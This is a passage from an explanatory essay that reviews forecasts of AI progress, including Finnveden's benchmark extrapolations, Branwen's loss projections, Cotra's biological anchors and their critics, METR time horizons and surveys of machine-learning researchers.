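In April 2022, Google published results for PaLM, which used about eight times GPT-3's training compute. Finnveden added them to his chart in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022). Google had not reported PaLM's loss, so he estimated it from the model's size and training text. PaLM's average score fell almost exactly on the curve he had fitted to GPT-3's results alone. PaLM scored above the curve for SuperGLUE, on the curves for common sense and reading comprehension, and below the curves for sentence completion, factual questions and pronoun puzzles.

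Finnveden didn't count this as a clear success. Google claimed to have improved its methods in the two years since GPT-3. Those improvements should have put PaLM above the trend, so PaLM arguably underperformed by only matching it. He also warned that the average depended on arbitrary weights, and that benchmarks that models had nearly solved were of little further use for forecasting.

The Chinchilla result, published a week before PaLM, showed that developers could reach a given loss with less compute, which brought high benchmark scores closer. The size of the saving was hard to estimate. One reader overlaid the old and new curves and estimated that it was a hundredfold. Finnveden replied that the two teams' losses were not comparable because they had used different text, and that the old curve on the reader's chart left out the allowance Finnveden had made for Kaplan's contradiction.

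Finnveden updated the chart again in 2023, using Hoffmann's formula for the loss and Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI had reported GPT-4's results on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks he tracked. The table compares GPT-4's scores on those four with GPT-3's scores and with the curves, which he had now fitted to both GPT-3 and PaLM.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 against the curve |
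|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, harder set | School science | 51.5 | 96.3 | Above |
| HellaSwag | Most plausible ending | 79.3 | 95.3 | On the curve |
| WinoGrande | What a pronoun refers to | 77.7 | 87.5 | Below |
| DROP | Counting and arithmetic on a passage | 36.5 | 80.9 | Below |

GPT-4's average was again on trend. With about 65 times the compute, the normalised average of the four tests rose from 50% to 86%, taking 100% as the maximum on each. But GPT-4 had also been trained further on human preferences, which the curves did not cover. Finnveden had expected better methods to lift it above the trend, so it too had perhaps fallen slightly short of his expectations. In his revised chart, the average reached 90% at about 10 times GPT-4's compute and 95% at about 1,000 times, but developers soon stopped reporting most of these tests.

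Epoch AI tested the method more systematically in 2023. Extrapolations over one tenfold increase in compute were off by an average of about 6 percentage points, and longer extrapolations had larger errors. Finnveden had extrapolated over as many as six tenfold increases.

Epoch AI also made its own forecast that scores on BIG-Bench would pass the human level of 80% at around 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, with about a 90% chance of this happening by 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. In June 2024, Anthropic reported a score of 93% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of the more difficult tasks. This supports the forecast only loosely, because Anthropic has not published the model's training compute and the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

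### Branwen's projection of the loss

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen made a simpler projection that left benchmarks out. He used the curve that Brown and colleagues had fitted to the GPT-3 models,

$$L(C) = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048}$$

with *C* in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days give a loss of 1.73. A thousand times more compute would give 1.24, a fall of 28%.

Branwen compared this with the previous step to show how much it might mean. He put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and wrote that GPT-3 had halved it. He asked what another 30% reduction would bring if halving the loss had brought so many new abilities.

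The comparison appears to mix bits and nats. Branwen based GPT-2's figure on a perplexity of about 10, which corresponds to a loss of 3.32 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 10), while GPT-3's 1.73 is in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss is the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.30, so the fall to 1.73 is about 25%. Finnveden's chart gives a similar loss, 2.2, for the GPT-3 model closest to GPT-2 in size.

The mistake made Branwen's argument look weaker than it was, because the projected fall in loss seemed much smaller than the fall from GPT-2 to GPT-3. In the right units, the projected fall is 28%, which is slightly larger. Someone impressed by GPT-3's improvement over GPT-2 therefore had reason to expect another of similar size, at least as measured by loss.

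Developers have since trained models with more than a thousand times GPT-3's compute, but they have not published losses on OpenAI's test text, so outsiders can't check the forecast of 1.24. Hoffmann's later formula gives different results because it includes a floor of 1.69 nats on DeepMind's text, which is loss that no model can remove. By that formula, GPT-3 has a loss of about 2.00, and a well-balanced model with a thousand times the compute has a loss of about 1.79. The total falls by only 11%, but the part above the floor falls by about 70%.

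In a footnote, Branwen also estimated when a model would predict text as well as a person, though he called the extrapolation irresponsible. He guessed that GPT-3's loss was about twice a person's. Closing the gap would then take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, which would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020. Developers would reach that level in 2027 if the compute of the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, or in 2038 if they waited for better hardware and methods to cut the cost to $1 billion.

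The guess about how well people predict the next token was probably wrong. Judging by Shlegeris and colleagues' later tests, models had already passed people at this task, so we can't use either date to estimate when models would match people at anything else.

### Whether anyone would pay

None of these curves could show whether developers would buy the compute, but the researcher Andy Jones argued in *Are we in an AI overhang?* (July 2020) that they soon would. He used "overhang" to mean a period when people could already build transformative AI but had not realised it. He thought GPT-3 would prompt Google, Facebook and similar companies to start projects a hundred times larger, "with timelines measured in months".

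Jones based his case on company budgets. He estimated that GPT-3 cost $5 million for compute and perhaps $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment, so a $1 billion model would take about 1% of that. He also thought that compute could become much cheaper. His $5 million estimate was based on data-centre processors, on which a petaflop/s-day cost about $1,000. Gaming cards were a tenth of the price of those processors, and could in principle provide the same amount of compute for only $25.

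Jones thought few of the possible obstacles would last long. A version of GPT-3 a thousand times larger would need about 10 trillion tokens, fewer than the world's books contain. Connecting 500,000 processors might be a serious problem, and several simultaneous projects at a hundred times GPT-3's scale could use up NVIDIA's supply. Companies might also hesitate because competitors could build similar models and drive profits towards zero, but Jones expected the savings from replacing human work to outweigh this concern.

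Branwen agreed that the money was available but doubted that anyone would spend it. He thought that Google Brain was too practical for such a gamble, that DeepMind wanted to reproduce the brain's abilities one at a time, and that neither believed in scaling as OpenAI did. He considered an arms race unlikely. In late October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, he noted that nobody else had announced a comparable model larger than Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters.

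Branwen was right for about a year. Nine months after publishing his own post, Jones called it "shrill" and wrote that persuading people with large budgets had proved much harder than he had thought. PaLM, which used eight times GPT-3's compute, was released 21 months after the post. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first model to use more than a hundred times GPT-3's compute was Google's Gemini Ultra, in December 2023.

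In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen wrote that several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3 and that DeepMind and Google Brain were now prioritising scaling. He still expected the largest companies to keep their best models from the public for fear of bad publicity. In a later note, he called this his most important wrong prediction. ChatGPT's popularity, which nobody at OpenAI had foreseen either, had alarmed Google and its rivals into releasing their own models.

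Neil Thompson of MIT and colleagues collected results from more than a thousand papers for *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) and concluded that progress along current lines was quickly becoming economically and environmentally unsustainable. In a 2021 article for *IEEE Spectrum*, they estimated that halving an image classifier's error rate takes more than 500 times the compute, and that training a system with a 5% error rate on ImageNet would cost $100 billion.

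Branwen objected that Thompson's team had pieced its curves together from unrelated papers instead of running controlled experiments, and that the curves predicted badly. This is a fair criticism of the method, but by Kaplan's formula, halving a language model's loss takes about a million times the compute, so the optimists' own curve was even less encouraging than Thompson's. Both sides accepted that each further gain would require a large increase in compute, but they disagreed about how much a small fall in error was worth.

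The table shows how training costs changed. The figures are not strictly comparable because Sam Altman's statement about GPT-4 may cover more than the final training run.

| Model | Year | Compute relative to GPT-3 | Estimated training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 1 | $1–5 million |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 65 | more than $100 million (Altman) |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 1,700 | about $500 million (Epoch AI) |

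Thompson and colleagues were right that the demand for compute would outrun improvements in hardware. At Finnveden's 2020 price, Grok 4's training compute would have cost about $2 billion, so the price of compute had fallen only about fourfold while the amount used rose 1,700-fold. Developers made up the difference by spending more, which they have so far been able to afford. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and would pass $1 billion by 2027 if this continued.

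Company budgets grew beyond what Jones had imagined. He had put capital spending at about $20 billion a year each for Google, Amazon and Microsoft. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), the four companies' planned spending for the year was up 77% on 2025. Most of this money pays for data centres that also serve customers, so it can't be compared directly with the cost of training a model. It does show that the companies could afford $1 billion for a training run, as Jones had said. He was wrong to expect them to act on a research result, because most of the increase came after ChatGPT had shown that the public wanted the product.

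### From benchmark scores to useful work

Finnveden's cost estimates were, if anything, too high. He had estimated that coming close to the maximum on nearly all of his benchmarks would cost $1–10 billion, and GPT-4 did so on two of them for a little over $100 million. One reason is that methods improved faster than he had allowed for. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 180 over five years. Finnveden had written that a factor of 10 to 100 would not surprise him.

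The step from scores to jobs was weaker because Finnveden had data linking scores to loss but no measured curve linking scores to work. He could only compare the skills the tests seemed to require with those a job seemed to require, which he knew was risky. Models often solve a benchmark through statistical patterns its designers overlooked, and designers respond by keeping only the questions that current models get wrong. A score is then a poor measure of how far a model is from doing anything useful.

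He argued that one model that matched people on almost all the tests, with at most 100 examples of each, would be better evidence. With so few examples, it would have less chance to learn accidental patterns, and it could probably do many other tasks too. This is plausible, but none of the tests directly involved programming, which was on his list of jobs. He assumed that programming would improve along with the rest because GPT-3 was already fairly good at it.

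Customer service, another job on the list, required abilities that the benchmarks had not measured. In 2024, Yao and colleagues published *τ-bench*, in which a model has to help a simulated customer of a shop or an airline, follow the company's rules and change records in a database. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, completed fewer than half of the tasks. On the shop tasks, it had a less than 25% chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at the same task. Models usually answer each question in a question-answering test only once, so such a test does not reveal this kind of inconsistency.

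Later training closed much of this gap. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 completed 97% of the telephone-company tasks in a newer version of the test. But real customers are less predictable than simulated ones. The payments company Klarna said in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service staff. In 2025, its chief executive said the company had cut costs at the expense of quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again.

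Finnveden's forecast has done best on programming, the job for which he had the least benchmark evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its own software in May 2026. This is a company's claim about its own product, and people still direct much of the work, but the work goes well beyond the routine code Finnveden had in mind. However, these models were trained heavily with reinforcement learning on programming tasks, so their success doesn't show that high scores on the 2020 benchmarks would have been enough for a model to do this work.

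## Forecasts from the computation a powerful system would need

Benchmark curves did not show what score would be high enough to change the economy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, instead used the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much. She defined "transformative" roughly as raising world economic growth from 3% a year to 30%. When she posted the draft on the web forum LessWrong that September, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that many of its inputs were still changing.

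### The training formula

For most of her estimates, Cotra used one formula:

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

*F* is the compute the model uses per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much as a person does in a second. A language model processes three or four words in that time. *H* is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience in one useful data point. The last term is the number of data points that a model with *P* parameters needs.

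Her central estimate for the human brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. She converted computation to parameters using the ratio in existing networks, where each parameter takes part in 1 to 100 operations per run. She estimated from speaking speeds and reaction times that the network would run 0.1 to 10 times a second. The result was a wide range centred on 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses and about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 has.

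Language models also supplied evidence for the data term. Cotra combined learning theory with measured scaling laws and settled on an exponent α of about 0.8 and a *K* of about 1,700. Kaplan's formulas for parameters and data imply the same exponent, since the two limits on loss fall together when data grows as *N*<sup>0.076/0.095</sup>. For a model of GPT-3's size, Cotra's term gives 1.7 trillion data points, nearly six times the number of tokens OpenAI used. Her estimate was, if anything, too low. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter that followed from Chinchilla would give 3.5 trillion for the same model, and at 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters it gives about nine times as much data as Cotra's term.

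### Effective horizon length

Developers can improve a model only if they can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. The effective horizon length of a task is how much experience the model needs before they can tell. For predicting text it is about one token, because the next token immediately shows how good the prediction was. If the effects of a decision take a year to appear, each data point might contain a year of experience, and the model has to run for that whole year of experience. A horizon of one subjective year therefore requires about 500,000 times as much compute as a horizon of one minute.

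Cotra illustrated this with a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second:

$$10^{11} \times 3600 \times 1700 \times (3 \times 10^9)^{0.8} \approx 2 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

That would have cost about $200 million in 2020, so she was not surprised that nobody had done it.

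Cotra feared that transformative AI would need long horizons because a model that could take over arbitrary jobs or do original research would have to learn new skills far more efficiently than GPT-3. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of human reading and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. Cotra doubted that researchers could write such an efficient learning method by hand. She thought they would more likely have to train a model to become a good learner, which researchers call meta-learning. Evolution had selected animals for this ability over generations lasting months or years, so she used the length of a generation as a naive guess for the horizon.

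She also listed ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward an action they expect to help later, as parents do when they reward a child for doing homework. A model can learn short reasoning steps, combine many of them to reach a decision, and then learn to imitate the result. Skills learned on short tasks may carry over to longer ones. She estimated that a typical game of the video game Dota lasts about 20 minutes. OpenAI's program played it very well with a horizon of about two minutes, because its quick combat skills made up for mediocre strategy.

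Most training would mix skills with different horizons. In one of her simple models, a share *q* of the data teaches one-second skills, the same share of the remainder teaches ten-second skills, and so on up to a billion seconds, or 32 years. The average horizon is then

$$H = \sum_{n=0}^{8} q(1-q)^n\,10^n + (1-q)^9\,10^9 \text{ seconds}$$

If *q* is 0.8, the average is 15 minutes. If *q* is 0.2, it is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much computation. Nobody knew how to measure *q*. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and thought that anything from one second to several years was plausible.

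### Six anchors and their weights

Since no single comparison with biology was clearly right, Cotra used six and gave each a probability. For three of them, she applied the formula to a brain-sized network, using a different horizon each time.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
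| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | One parameter per byte of the human genome, 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor | – | – | 10% |

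Every entry is the middle of a wide distribution. Uncertainty about the horizon alone spreads each of the three brain-sized estimates over a factor of 1,000, and the lifetime and evolution estimates have standard deviations of about five orders of magnitude.

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by a billion seconds. She raised the result a thousandfold, partly because models already needed far more data than a person gets in a lifetime. She thought even this estimate was too low, because DeepMind had used about 10²³ FLOP on a program that played StarCraft in 2019, and she reasoned that if a little more compute were enough for transformative AI, some company would have built it. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and gave less weight to those up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one.

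The genome anchor starts from the fact that evolution searched over genomes of only 750 megabytes, not over whole brains. Cotra found evidence against this anchor in her video-game example. Mice have genomes about as large as ours, so by this reasoning a model that learns games quickly should have cost only a little over $2 million, yet nobody had built one.

Most of the computation in Cotra's evolution estimate comes from tiny worms. She assumed that an average of 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode, 10⁴ FLOP per second. Over about 10¹⁶ seconds, that gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. She treated this as a generous upper estimate because an engineer could use smaller populations and clearer tests than nature did.

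### From a requirement to a date

Cotra then projected how fast the requirement would fall and how fast the affordable compute would rise. According to Epoch AI's summary, she assumed that better methods would halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor. She also assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country.

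The table shows how this produces a date for the medium-horizon anchor. Multiplying the central inputs gives 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP, but Cotra's simulation, which drew each input from a range, gave a median of 3 × 10³⁴. The table starts from that median and halves it every 2.5 years from 2020. It also uses her 2020 price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, her guess of $1 billion for the largest training run in 2025, and American GDP growth of 3% a year.

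| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest run | Affordable FLOP | Required FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10³³ |
| 2035 | 6 × 10¹⁸ | $32 billion | 2 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10³² |
| 2045 | 10²⁰ | $440 billion | 5 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³¹ |

The available computation reaches the amount needed in about 2044. The same calculation gives about 2035 for the short-horizon anchor and the late 2050s for the long-horizon anchor, if methods keep improving that long. A thousandfold difference in the horizon therefore changes the date by roughly a decade.

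Epoch AI reports that Cotra's model, with all the anchors combined, put the chance of transformative AI at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The model's median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision. In August 2022 she moved her median to about 2040. She had come to think that a model able to automate AI research might be enough, and that much of this work, such as programming, gives quick feedback and so needs only short horizons.

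### A trillion times more compute

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who studied AI timelines, offered a more direct way to judge the requirement. "OOM" stands for order of magnitude. He asked readers to imagine that developers in 2020 suddenly had a trillion times more compute, and to estimate how likely they would be to build transformative AI within a few years. He sketched five projects they might try:

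- a game-playing network scaled up enormously and trained on many games as well as text
- a vastly larger GPT, with many copies organised like a bureaucracy
- artificial creatures evolving in simulated worlds
- engineering by brute force, testing huge numbers of designs in simulation
- a crude model of a scanned brain, adjusted until it works

Kokotajlo thought it very likely that at least one would succeed. A trillion times GPT-3's compute is about 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP, ten times the median of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. Agreeing with him therefore meant rejecting most of the probability she gave to higher requirements.

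This also affects near-term dates. Suppose a reader puts the chance of success at 80% and has no reason to think that the last few orders of magnitude matter most. Spreading the 80% evenly across the orders of magnitude gives a 40% chance that a million times GPT-3's compute, or 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, would be enough. Under the table's assumptions, the compute Cotra expected to be affordable by 2030, combined with better methods, would be equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP, yet she gave only an 8% chance by that year. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, Epoch AI later judged a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP feasible by then, without counting better methods.

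The even spread is only a convenient assumption, and imagining a project is not evidence that it would work. The thought experiment was still useful, because it required judgements about specific projects instead of about nematodes or generation lengths. Kokotajlo did not reject the method, and in a review posted under *Draft report on AI timelines* he called the report the best thing ever written on AI timelines, though he wanted the distribution moved substantially towards lower requirements.

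### Objections to the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked the method in December 2021. Scott Alexander summarized the criticism a few months later in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Yudkowsky argued that engineers do not copy nature's methods, so there is no reason to expect their products to use similar resources. Cars have no leg muscles, for example, and telescopes differ from eyes by many orders of magnitude. If he is right, we cannot estimate the compute a laboratory needs from the compute that evolution used.

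Cotra had some evidence that nature is a usable guide. In a brief comparison, Paul Christiano, one of her advisers, found that human technologies typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. These ranges are wide, but they suggest a relationship.

In a 2026 comment in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, the reader David Schneider-Joseph pointed out a different problem with such comparisons, which included dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. They would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, but Cotra used it to describe the algorithms of 2020. If the estimate fits the methods of 2000, then by her own rate of progress the computation required in 2020 should have been about 250 times lower. That would make the medium-horizon date nearly seven years earlier.

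Yudkowsky also argued that progress depends on new ideas, for which extra compute is a poor substitute. He challenged readers to build a professional-level Go program with 2006 methods and 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that reached that level a decade later. He expected someone to find a better paradigm well before 2050, which would make Cotra's dates too late. Cotra had partly allowed for this. According to Epoch AI, she thought her model underestimated the probability of transformative AI by the later dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes to it by then.

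The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue, since falling hardware prices eventually make any amount of compute affordable. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026) that every forecast has background assumptions and that the model was still useful because it turned this one into a date. The worked example supports nostalgebraist more than this reply suggests. If the price of compute had stopped falling in 2025, the medium-horizon date would move from about 2044 to 2062, even with no limit on better methods.

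David Roodman, an economist who reviewed the draft, disliked the way it combined the anchors. Cotra took a weighted average of their distributions:

$$p(x) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i(x)$$

Roodman noted that the anchors contradict one another even though they are all meant to estimate the same quantity. When a statistician has several independent measurements of one quantity, the usual method is to multiply the distributions and rescale the result:

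$$p(x) \propto \prod_i p_i(x)$$

Averaging two probability distributions can give a very different forecast from multiplying them. For example, if two estimates are centred on 10³¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, averaging them gives a distribution with two separate peaks, while multiplying them gives a single peak at 10³⁶, which is unlikely under either estimate.

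Other readers answered that the anchors are rival hypotheses rather than measurements. If short horizons are enough, the long-horizon estimate is wrong, and multiplying the two would produce confidence in a figure nobody argued for. This reply is convincing for the three horizon anchors. Roodman also suggested combining the lifetime and evolution anchors in one model, treating a network's training as the lifetime and researchers' search for better designs as evolution.

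### How quickly methods improved

Alexander concluded in 2026 that Cotra's main mistake was to underestimate algorithmic progress. She had warned that she had spent less time on it than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was an OpenAI study by Hernandez and Brown (2020). They took six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 and retrained each until it matched AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months.

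Cotra lengthened this halving time to two to three years. She reasoned that researchers had optimised directly for image classification but could not optimise directly for a transformative model that did not exist yet. She also thought progress might have to come separately in vision, language and movement. For language models, her adjustment was in the wrong direction. Ho and colleagues later estimated a halving time of eight months, which means nearly threefold progress a year, compared with about 1.3-fold in Cotra's model. Alexander attributes the gap to the choice of AlexNet's task, image classification, for which researchers had already found most of the easy improvements.

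A single rate of algorithmic progress may be misleading. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most of the measured gains came from changes that help more at larger scales, especially the switch to the Transformer. In small models, the individual improvements they tested accounted for much less.

### Grading the forecast

Alexander reports that "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better methods, grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and her successor Tom Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. He multiplies 3.6-fold growth in physical compute by threefold algorithmic progress, both from Epoch AI's data. Alexander credits a report card by John Crox, who updated Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy. But in *Takeoff speeds update*, Crox (2025) has effective compute growing about 12-fold a year, with physical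 compute up four- to fivefold, against about 2.5-fold in Davidson's original model.

The expected 3.6 is harder to trace, and it equals Alexander's figure for measured growth in physical compute. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply to growth of about 2.5 times a year, the same as Davidson's figure. Her assumptions for 2020 to 2025, when she expected spending to rise rapidly, give about 5.5 times a year. Actual growth was faster than all of these, by an amount that depends on the period.

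Her forecast of physical compute was close. She expected the largest run of 2025 to use about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶, at roughly half the $1 billion cost she had allowed. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* used more recent data in 2022 but was less accurate. It projected 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 2025, with an upper bound of 1.4 × 10²⁶.

Alexander argues that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations. In the worked example, raising the rate to threefold a year moves the medium-horizon date from 2044 to 2032, but only without her limits on total progress. For the short-horizon anchor, she limited total improvement to about a hundredfold, which a threefold annual rate would reach in just over four years. With that limit, the faster rate brings the short-horizon date forward by only about a year.

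Alexander also writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's growth rates. Crox found that those rates alone moved full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. To reach about 2030, he also had to lower the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP. He lowered it because he estimated that the systems of late 2024 could already automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which he admitted was hard to support with data. Updating the growth rates therefore explains about half of the change in date, and the rest comes from a new guess about the training requirement.

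We still don't know whether Cotra's estimate of the required compute was right. If methods improved threefold a year, Grok 4's compute was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. This is ten times the median of the lifetime anchor and a hundredth of the short-horizon median. If compute adjusted for better methods grows 10.7-fold a year, developers would pass the short-horizon median in 2027 and the medium-horizon median in late 2030. So far, the record shows at most that the lifetime anchor, her lowest, was probably too low.

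Alexander thought that the anchors hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest cancelled out and left an average close to the most plausible anchor. A critic on LessWrong answered that a sensible average does not show that the method is sound. If the same reasoning also produces an estimate based on nematodes, readers have reason to distrust its other estimates. Alexander was unsure whether the averaging had worked as intended or by luck.

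Alexander also wrote that no new paradigm on the scale Yudkowsky had predicted had appeared by 2026. The critic disagreed, pointing to reasoning models, which improve their answers by using more compute when they run. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier GPT generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. Others replied that long reasoning adds to the cost of every answer, so the compute used for it can't grow by as many orders of magnitude as training compute has. Reasoning models still use networks trained on text, so they are a weak example of the complete break that Yudkowsky described. But training compute, the quantity that Cotra's model tracked, had become a worse guide to ability on its own.

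Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI-testing organisation Apollo Research, had raised a more general objection in 2022. According to Alexander, he argued that Cotra's model was overconfident because she had entered single values for important rates instead of distributions. These rates matter because their effects compound. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that with superforecasters' figures in place of Cotra's price and spending assumptions, her model gave only about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070.

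### Measured task lengths are a different quantity

METR, which ran the 2025 trial of programmers' productivity, also publishes "time horizons" for AI models. It records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve for the probability of success:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs to do a task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, with a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. METR considers its tasks too few or too short to measure longer horizons reliably.

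METR's horizon and Cotra's effective horizon are both lengths of time, but METR's describes what a finished model can do, while Cotra's describes how much experience each training data point contains. A longer effective horizon requires more training compute. A longer METR horizon is one result of training, and seems to rise with compute. In a discussion of *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, one reader estimated from a rough fit to four GPT models that METR's horizon grows about threefold for every tenfold increase in compute.

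Alexander treats training horizon and task length as the same when he writes that METR's results rule out the "seconds" anchor, since models can already do tasks that take people seconds and are not yet transformative. The results don't rule it out, because the short-horizon anchor is the claim that feedback within seconds or minutes is enough to train a transformative model using about 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 methods, and nobody has trained a model on that scale. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next token, with an effective horizon of about one token, now complete tasks that take people hours. Cotra thought this kind of generalization from short training to long tasks might make long horizons unnecessary.

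The support is partial because developers now also train models by reinforcement learning on tasks whose result is known only after many steps, which gives that training a longer effective horizon than text prediction. Developers have not published enough about it to work out the average horizon for a whole model, so METR's measurements can't yet show which of Cotra's horizons was right.

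## Forecasts by judgement: surveys, prediction contests and a written scenario

Cotra used a model to turn judgements about compute and methods into a date. Other forecasters of the period stated their expectations directly. Researchers answered surveys, professional forecasters predicted benchmark scores for money, and one writer wrote a year-by-year scenario of the future. They could use evidence that wasn't in any trend curve, such as what developers seemed likely to try next, but readers often couldn't tell what a number was based on.

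### The 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers

For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote to all 2,652 authors at the 2018 meetings of two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS. About 20% replied, and 296 of them gave usable forecasts. Most participants answered in September and October 2019, between the announcements of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

The main question was about "human-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that could collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The tasks came from an American database of occupations. The team fitted a curve to three answers from each person and then combined the curves. The combined forecast put the chance at 10% by 2034, 50% by 2060 and 90% by 2107. Cotra's median for transformative AI, a different target, was 2052.

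The answers depended heavily on how the team asked. Some respondents gave the chance that such machines would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. Others gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%, and their dates were earlier. The published coefficient, which is on a logarithmic scale, implies that their wait was about 43% shorter, although the paper's text gives 57%. Each respondent's date for human-level machines also had no detectable relation to their dates for nearer milestones, so the two sets of answers do not seem to come from a single view of how AI would develop.

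A similar survey in 2016 had given a median of 2058, so the combined forecast had barely changed over three years that included the Transformer and GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed 49 people from the 2016 survey, using the older definition. Their median moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant. In late 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and got a median of 2047, 13 years earlier than in their survey of the year before.

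Each respondent also forecast three milestones. The table shows the median answers for the milestones that involve language, programming or mathematics. Only 11 to 23 people answered each version of each question.

| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as a fluent but untrained person | 5 | 30% | 80% |
| Write a ten-page college history essay that earns high grades | 10 | 50% | 85% |
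| Write simple algorithms in Python from a specification and examples | 10 | 40% | 70% |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 12.5 | 20% | 50% |
| Write a novel that reaches the *New York Times* bestseller list | 15 | 8% | 20% |

The first column comes from people who gave dates, and the other two come from people who gave probabilities. For the history essay, one group put a 50% chance at ten years away and the other put it at five.

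Researchers had become more optimistic about most of these tasks since 2016. The combined forecast for the bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, and 13 of the 18 milestones that appeared in both surveys moved closer. This happened even though the 2019 survey asked the stricter question of when someone would publicly achieve a milestone, not just when it would be feasible.

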